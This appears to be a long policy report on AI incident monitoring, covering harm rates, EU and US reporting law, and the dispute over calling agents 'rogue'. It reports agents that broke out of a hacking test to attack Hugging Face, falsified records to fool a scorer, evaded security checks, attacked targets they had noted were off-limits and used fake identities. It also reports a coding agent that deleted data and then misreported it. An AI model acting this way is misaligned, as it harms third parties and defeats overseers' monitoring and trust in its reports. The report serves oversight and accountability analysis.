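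The OECD's automated monitor then recorded the news coverage as a separate AI incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), as it had done with the first study. The OECD adjusts for attention in a different way on the monitor's home page, where it says that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share helps correct for growing press interest in AI, but it doesn't measure safety either, because a month of product launches would lower the share even if AI systems did just as much harm as before.

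### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Simon Mylius, who co-wrote the scheming study, worked with Mengesha and others on a method for avoiding this problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the method, which compares two periods to see whether harm has grown faster than exposure.

The analyst starts by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For the coding agents, the question could be "Among sessions with coding agents (subject) in which the agent may delete live data (opportunity), how many end in an unwanted deletion (risk event) per year (timeframe)?" Specifying all four parts prevents the analyst from dividing a count of one kind of event by the use of something else.

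The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree or if their range covers more than two orders of magnitude, such as from 100 to more than 10,000.

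Incident databases normally give only a lower bound on harm. Confidence in a crash rate can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of its two estimates, so an excellent count of crashes does not make up for a poor estimate of miles driven.

Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and places the result in one of four categories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
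|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence doesn't show a direction either way, the trend is labeled "unclassifiable". The labels are easy to misread, because total harm can grow even when a trend is labeled "mitigating", if use rises faster than the base rate falls.

To handle p, the method estimates harm from sources other than incident reports where it can. Otherwise, it assumes that biases stay much the same from one period to the next, so that they cancel out in the comparison. That assumption would be a poor one for June and July 2026.

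### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025, looking at conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database. It found two matching records in 2024, with an assessed harm count of two, and 12 in 2025, with a count between 10,014 and 110,025. Dividing the 2025 count by the 2024 count would suggest that harm had grown at least 5,000-fold.

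Nearly all of the increase came from two composite records, which do not describe individual events. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. A third composite record covers a warning from the American Psychological Association. Of the other nine records, three cover safety tests and six cover individual people. Counted as one harm each, those six make up less than 0.1 percent of even the lower total.

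Duplicates and composite stories similarly inflated the counts from the OECD's monitor. Matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but once the researchers removed the duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to their estimate of weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they inferred from OpenAI's evaluations of its models how often a chatbot gave an undesired response. They put the rate at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

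| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| With an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The trend is "mitigating", with medium confidence. (The paper prints the final division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the answer is right.) To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then ran many simulations with figures drawn from those ranges. The simulations gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent.

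The user estimate looks too high. According to the paper, about 249 million US adults use the internet, so 243 million weekly users would be almost all of them, and people who use several chatbots have probably been counted more than once. But this hardly affects the classification, because the same estimate went into both harm and exposure. The fall from 60 to 33 percent depends mostly on OpenAI's grading of its own models. Those grades came from conversations that OpenAI selected as challenging, and the paper applies them to every company's chatbots. If companion apps popular with teenagers did not improve as ChatGPT did, the estimate would not reflect that.

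Annual totals also hide a reversal. On the paper's assumptions, the total number of conversations with an undesired response was much higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number had fallen below its January 2024 level. It was about 31,000 in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The researchers acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

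Despite these weaknesses, the estimate is far more informative than the two counts from incident databases, because readers can see each assumption and replace it. The method also allows a case to be judged unclassifiable, as three of the paper's five are: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches, and investment scams that use deepfakes. The scams illustrate how low p can be even for a crime with an official complaints centre. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

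### Crashes per mile and voluntary reports

Automated vehicles are the fifth case, and the data are much better. US companies must report certain crashes, so p is probably high and fairly stable. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the trend is "mitigating", with a weight of 91 percent.

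The mileage is the weak point, because the researchers had to combine an industry association's estimates with milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced on X. Another paper by the group put the 2025 rate at about six per million miles, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is fairly certain that the rate fell. For it to have stayed at 9.4, the cars would have to have driven only about 108 million miles in 2025. That is unlikely, because Waymo alone announced that its cumulative total had grown from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026.

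Even this rate does not show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, because it includes crashes that were not the automated car's fault and is not compared with how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads.

Aviation has good figures for exposure, such as the number of flights, but NASA acknowledges that its voluntary safety reports still cannot provide accident rates. This is because nobody knows what share of problems people choose to report. A rise in reports might even be a good sign, if crews had become more willing to admit mistakes.

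Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their work to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to a drug. A cluster of reports can alert regulators to a side effect, but they need other data, such as the number of people taking the drug, to estimate how common it is. AI companies could estimate the equivalent figure for coding agents from their own records. Publishing it each month would make the Observatory's counts much easier to interpret, although the chance that a user posts about a problem would still be unknown.

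## Deciding whether an incident must be reported to a regulator

A few laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to a regulator, even if nobody outside the company knows about them. These laws define reportable incidents much more narrowly than the databases define incidents, and a few words in a law can determine whether a company must report. For example, lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

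### Who must report, and by when

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
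| To whom | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
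| Status in December 2026 | Formally in force, but the rules on what is "high-risk" are not | In force since August 2025 | In force | Starts in 2027 |
| Must anyone publish individual reports? | No | No | No | No |

A provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. General-purpose models "with systemic risk" are the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT.

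*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do. China had also adopted a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The EU's "serious incident"

The current text of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

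- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but is stricter. A power cut that engineers fully repaired might not count, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. The item on fundamental rights has no such limit, so read literally it could cover a single job applicant whom a system unlawfully rejected. The European Commission's draft guidance would narrow it to significant, large-scale interference, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

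The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended text, sets the latest dates by which a provider must report an incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. For example, software for ranking emergency calls might put a heart attack too low in the queue, and the caller dies. If the ambulance service learns of this on 1 March, the report is due by 11 March, even if nobody has finished investigating. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

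If the ambulance service cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires less reporting in sectors that already have their own reporting rules. For AI in medical devices, companies need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. If such a device contributed to a patient's death, the report would normally go through the medical-device system, so a count of AI-related deaths based only on Article 73 reports would miss that death.

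### What the delay to the high-risk rules changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as machinery and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

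Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the reporting duty as applying from that date to AI in certain regulated products.

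In practice, the duty may not yet bind anyone. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 refers to a category that has no working definition until December 2027. For high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin, the Act will generally apply to operators only after a significant change to the system's design. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this interpretation of the text, but it is hard to name a system whose provider clearly had to report under Article 73 in December 2026.

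The official guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but only a draft came out, that September. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the final version was supposed to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming a single agent, a single occurrence and a simple chain from cause to effect. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, does not fit those assumptions.

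### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 matters more for incidents involving AI agents, and the Omnibus did not delay it. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes these reports, but the Commission published a separate template for them in November 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

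"Without undue delay" gives no number of days, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI signed in 2025, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's list of four results does not mention cybersecurity, so a company that signed the code may have a deadline for an event that the Act might not cover.

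The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies must consider near misses when identifying risks, and that near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They need not report every near miss to the AI Office. Signatories also recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason to interpret the reporting threshold narrowly.

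Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules.

### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

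1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around that company's "controls or monitoring". This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

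The threshold for catastrophe is high; Arnold and Llerena quote it as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first item is also narrower than it looks. If a foreign government stole the weights of an American company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under that item until somebody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, including the fourth item, so it can require a report before any harm occurs. An incident that qualifies in one state will therefore qualify in the other, but companies will have less time to report it in New York.

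### Three events tested against the laws

The table applies these triggers to the Hugging Face break-in, the Replit deletion and a hypothetical suicide after long conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. This analysis, which is not a ruling, assumes that each event happened in December 2026 and affected people or companies in the EU. It also assumes that Article 73 is already binding, which is in doubt.

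| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No. A hacking test is not a "high-risk" use | Disputed. The main model was not "placed on the market", and the harm may not be "serious harm to property" | Probably not. Nobody suffered "death or bodily injury", and a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is hard to show |
| Replit deletion | No. A general coding tool is not "high-risk" | Probably not. The user recovered the data, so "serious harm to property" is doubtful | No. The agent misled its user, not "the frontier developer" |
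| Chatbot linked to a suicide | Probably not. A general chatbot is not "high-risk" | Possibly, if the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to "the death of a person" | Probably not. One death is not a catastrophe under the law, and a conversation is not obviously a "loss of control" |

The Hugging Face case is the most contested. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, while lawyers disagreed about what the Act covers. Anselm Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Herbosch and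 Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but that future incidents of this kind may not have to be reported.

There are at least three ways around the exemption:

- GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. It ran only about 5 percent of the attacking agents, but neither the definition of a serious incident nor the quoted duty in Article 55 sets a minimum share.
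- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked live servers. However, OpenAI had planned a contained test, and it would be odd if a test changed its legal category because the containment failed.
- Apollo Research argues that a company's internal use of a system can bring it under the Act. The Act's definition of "putting into service" does include a company's own use, but only "in the Union", so the argument would depend on where OpenAI's staff used the prototype or its output.

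The first argument seems the strongest, because it doesn't require an unusual interpretation of "testing" or "use". This argument would not apply if only an unreleased model had been involved.

Even if the Act applies, the loss of private code and credentials may not amount to serious harm to property. The code of practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the event better. If the five days began on 20 July, when the two companies matched their findings, OpenAI had until 25 July to send its first report.

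The Replit deletion took place in July 2025, before any of these duties applied. If it happened again, the company behind the model, not Replit, would have to consider Article 55. SB 53 covers only deception of the developer, so it would not cover the agent's false statement that the data could not be restored, even if it counted as deception. A permanent loss would be harder to decide in the EU, because the Act does not say how much a database has to be worth before its destruction counts as serious.

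The suicide is the only one of the three events that involves a death, yet only Article 55 is likely to cover it. Even under Article 55, somebody has to judge whether the chatbot contributed to the death. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes wrongful-death lawsuits in the United States in which families allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The word "indirectly" makes such a case easier to count, but a provider could still argue that the person would have died anyway. The duty also depends on the size of the model, so a companion app that ran on a small model would have no duty under Article 55, even if its conversations were worse.

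### When a report depends on deception

To apply the EU's definition, a company has to find out what harm occurred and whether its system contributed, but it doesn't have to decide what the model was trying to do. The first three items in SB 53 are similar, but the fourth requires a judgement about the model's behaviour.

In July, Arnold and Llerena checked the Hugging Face break-in against each part of the fourth item. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, because the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might also have just used every available means to solve the task, and nobody had yet published evidence that they hid their efforts.

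The August investigations supplied some of that evidence. Agents had falsified records of their commands to fool the automated scorer, and they had often reasoned about how to get past security checks at OpenAI. This strengthens the case for "deceptive techniques", but it doesn't settle whether a scorer is part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The security checks fit that phrase better, because they are there to detect or stop the agents, whereas the scorer marks their answers.

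The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Without the exclusion, companies might have to report their own deception tests whenever a model failed badly enough. But a company can't use it to avoid reporting deception that happened during some other kind of test.

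Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, and much more would have to happen for it to lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could probably do so just by arguing that this condition was not met.

In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5's fake identities and edited history were deception in the ordinary sense, but they would count under SB 53 only if the model had also deceived Anthropic, its developer, to get around Anthropic's controls. Deceiving the software maintainer it targeted or the institute that ran the test would not be enough.

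A test based on deception is also hard to apply in time. If SB 53's 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, it would have ended on 4 August. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published the evidence about falsified records on 26 August, although OpenAI may have had some of it earlier. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so requiring the information before anyone has to report makes little sense.

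Still, only the fourth item in California's definition can give a regulator a warning before anyone is hurt. The EU's definition has no equivalent, so a model deceiving its developer for months would not count as a serious incident unless it led to one of the listed harms.

### What companies have reported so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but had not formally reported another incident, involving the online software registry RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). Outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about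 the incident but had received no official report.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. The Next Web and Hennis wrote in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it, but Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported it. The disagreement may come from an ambiguous statement by a Commission spokesperson. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says the spokesperson confirmed "an incident report from OpenAI", which could mean its earlier report about Hugging Face.

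If OpenAI reported the wiki incident, it may not have been required to. Hennis notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and a dormant website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. A company might report such an event anyway to avoid an argument with its regulator, especially after promising to disclose more. The number of reports would then depend partly on how cautious companies are.

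The Commission did not say when the wiki report arrived or which article it came under. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had a deadline or, if so, whether it met it. None of the reports appears to be public.

### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow reporting trigger keeps the number of reports small and lets regulators focus on serious events. But Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies must report only deaths and enormous losses, governments will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. Incidents that stay inside a company are the most likely to be missed. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents when outsiders are harmed.

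A broad trigger produces earlier warnings but many more reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the volume of automated alerts already burdens the staff who check them. If companies had to report 20,000 of the "tens of thousands" of episodes that Axios described, a regulator with ten reviewers, each assessing five reports a day, would need 400 working days to get through them. Companies might also look less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or not at all.

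They propose making the first report easy to file. Companies would send a short notice about a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Fuller reports could follow once the company had dealt with the problem, and less urgent cases could be combined into periodic summaries. Companies would have to report any loss of control or deception, but an event could also require a report without involving either. The law would reserve narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

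This seems better than either extreme, because a company can describe an unexpected break-in long before it can say whether a model was deceptive. Regulators would still have to define "unexpected". It may have been unexpected in May 2026 for agents to get around restrictions during tests, but a company could reasonably say that it no longer was by December. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators limited power to revise the list as these events become better understood.

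### The OECD's common form

Regulators with identical reporting triggers would still receive reports that are hard to compare if each asked for different information. To make reports easier to compare, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident and has no legal force. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD intends it as a global benchmark across industries. A country could adopt the criteria while keeping its own deadlines and rules about who must report.

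If the EU and California both used the framework, for example, two reports about the Hugging Face break-in would describe the harm and the systems involved in the same terms. An analyst with access to both could recognise that they described one event and avoid counting it twice. At present each regulator might receive a different description, and neither has to publish it.

The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. If a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the deception could therefore be a critical safety incident in California but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Sidhu and colleagues describe another proposal, by Dixon and Frase, which builds on the OECD's definition but also covers near misses. The proposal would standardise details such as the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and who was affected.

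A shared form would make individual reports easier to compare, but not the totals from different jurisdictions. A suicide linked to a chatbot might be counted in the EU but not in California, even if both regulators asked the same questions.

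## How names and totals shape policy and accountability

In the United States, most of the official pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in came from politicians and law enforcers rather than from regulators acting on an incident report. They described the event in different terms, which pointed to different remedies. Calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" suggests research on models and a pause in training them. Calling the event a "security incident" or "data breach" suggests applying data protection laws, and calling it an "operational failure" raises the question of what managers knew and whether they are liable.

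Describing an incident in only one way can leave out a remedy that another description would suggest. The Hugging Face break-in involved both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists these as separate causes of unintentional harm, and warns that remedies aimed only at models could neglect oversight.

### What officials called it and what they wanted

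The attorneys general of 15 states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), 29 members of the House of Representatives (Representative Casar's office, 2026) and Senator Richard Blumenthal (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) sent separate letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alabama's attorney general also issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation by the subcommittee he chairs, which oversees disaster management. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes his letter.

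| Who | Words for the event or its cause | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, 3 August | OpenAI "unleashed" a model; "misconduct" | Preservation of documents, protection for whistleblowers and a halt to some hacking tests |
| 29 House members, 10 August | "Rogue AI model"; "potential negligence" | The logs, answers to 23 questions, hearings and federal rules |
| Alabama's attorney general, 24 August | "Data breach"; "complete lack of oversight" | A response to a subpoena |
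| Senator Blumenthal, 9 September | "Rogue operation"; "stunning failure" | A list of all similar incidents, and mandatory independent audits |
| Senator Hawley, September | "AI models going rogue"; "reckless" | Internal communications, technical details and the reasons for leaders' decisions |

Officials' choice of words was a poor guide to the remedies they sought. Blumenthal, Hawley and the House members all used "rogue", but they mostly pressed OpenAI about its own conduct, and Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". The 15 attorneys general never used the word in their letter, yet they made the demand closest to a pause. They told OpenAI to stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it showed it could do so safely.

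Officials' legal powers better explain their wording. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, so they have a practical reason to describe the event as a breach or corporate misconduct. Alabama's headline called it a "massive" data breach, which is hard to reconcile with the known losses of credentials, four private code repositories and a few customer datasets. Hawley's subcommittee has a broader remit, and his investigation also covers "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

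In one case, the request did match the description. Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee, a Republican and a Democrat, treated the event as a security incident and asked for a briefing. They questioned "the rigor with which OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments", according to the committee's Democrats.

OpenAI answered the House members on 31 August. In a follow-up letter that his office published, Representative Greg Casar called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs. He also wrote that it revealed "significant security errors on the part of OpenAI", including improper sandboxing. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and was strengthening its "security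 and alignment practices", a phrase that covers both the company's defences and the model.

### The argument that "rogue" protects the company

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that this language could undermine the investigations. In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not reflect any intent or knowledge of the model's own. OpenAI's managers set the agent's goals and the limits on what it could do, even if it took thousands of steps without approval.

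A report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which the law can hold a company accountable. The report argues that an investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved will be drawn into treating the event as new and unforeseeable. A company would choose to defend itself on those grounds. The report recommends starting instead with what the company decided and who was responsible.

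Their main evidence is a timeline of 64 days, which they assembled mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An alert about network probing led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using an internal service as a message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
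| 5–7 July | Another alert showed that agents had taken administrator control of that service | Made partial fixes, then resumed the hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | A further alert came, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible | Shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and running them on 25 July |
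| 29 July | Staff found a last copy of the model still running | End of the 64 days |

The decision on 7 July is the most damaging. In May OpenAI had seen only part of the agents' activity, and early signs are easy to overrate once the outcome is known. By July it knew that agents had taken over an internal system, and it restarted the tests after partial repairs. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. The last two and a half weeks of the timeline are evidence of how OpenAI responded to a break-in that had already happened.

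Nguyen and colleagues also note that nearly everything known about the event comes from four accounts. OpenAI wrote one and presented another at Black Hat, a security conference, and Hugging Face and the outside investigators supplied the other two. METR's report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated. The most detailed independent account therefore covers the agents' behaviour, and no equivalent account covers management's. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

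OpenAI's wording gives the argument some support. In a heading in its technical report, the company says it detected "the unexpected model behavior". After the alerts in June and early July, the behavior should not have been entirely unexpected. But Nguyen and colleagues also attribute "rogue" to AI companies, when journalists and politicians did the most to spread that word. A column in Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint in August, calling "going rogue" and "escape" convenient for the companies.

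Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, holds much the same view. On 25 September, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, as reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026).

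Brinsa cautions that this is one official's view, not law. In 2024, Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a company should not be liable merely for making a product that others might misuse. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also wanted proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. By that standard, the FTC would have to show not only that OpenAI's managers ignored warnings, but also who was hurt and how badly.

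The question of who chose the target could matter most in criminal law. At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee entitled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's. This helps OpenAI whatever the agents are called, because the defence rests on what its staff intended. It also makes Blumenthal's suggestion of a federal crime hard to prove.

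### Why the model's behaviour still matters

The fact that people made every model and every test doesn't explain why some models break out of tests and others don't. METR found that some agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. These transcripts are a clear exception to Ferguson's claim that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what they had been told. They are evidence about the model, and anyone planning to give it access to a live system would want to know about them.

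OpenAI's management was probably not the only cause, because the UK AI Security Institute also saw unsanctioned attacks in its own tests, mostly by one of Anthropic's models. The institute had turned off safeguards and misconfigured some prompts, so its results do not show that models misbehave regardless of conditions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the pattern across several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still can't.

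The two explanations lead to different repairs. The PocketOS deletion is a simple case, because the agent had explicit safety rules and broke them, as Brinsa describes. It also found, in a file unrelated to its task, a credential that could delete the live database, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by restricting the credential, without changing the model. That repair is quicker and probably the first one to make. But an agent that handles email or payments needs some access that could cause damage, so restricting access can't replace a model that follows its rules.

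Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI shut them down once it acted, which supports this. The incident still points to problems with OpenAI's monitoring, since the company took a week to notice the attack, and with the model, since the agents tried to get past security checks.

Evidence that a model misbehaved can also strengthen the case against the company. If OpenAI had good reason to think its model would break out of tests, its decision to resume on 7 July was more careless than if the model had always stayed within its limits. An investigator who ignores the model's record would miss some of the best evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

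### A label that can require a pause

OpenAI's safety policy defines "critical" as the highest level of danger, and OpenAI had pledged to pause development of a model that reached it. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the break-in appeared to show OpenAI's models had already reached that level.

That month, OpenAI stopped training and running the models involved without using the label. Altman said in an interview published on 28 July that the company had "paused training", and the House members asked whether he meant every model or only the prototype. By early October, the company had also paused some work on its latest Astra model, after tests indicated that it could reach the critical level for hacking. Mawson quotes OpenAI as calling the Astra model "the first model we are designating at this level", so the company had not given that designation to the prototype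 behind most of the attack.

If a company pauses without applying the label, it can end the pause whenever it likes. Applying the label at least lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised. But the company still decides when to apply it, and because a pause is expensive, it has a reason not to. The policy also ties the label to what a model can do, so calling a model "rogue" or "misaligned" would not by itself trigger anything.

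### The numbers that reach policymakers

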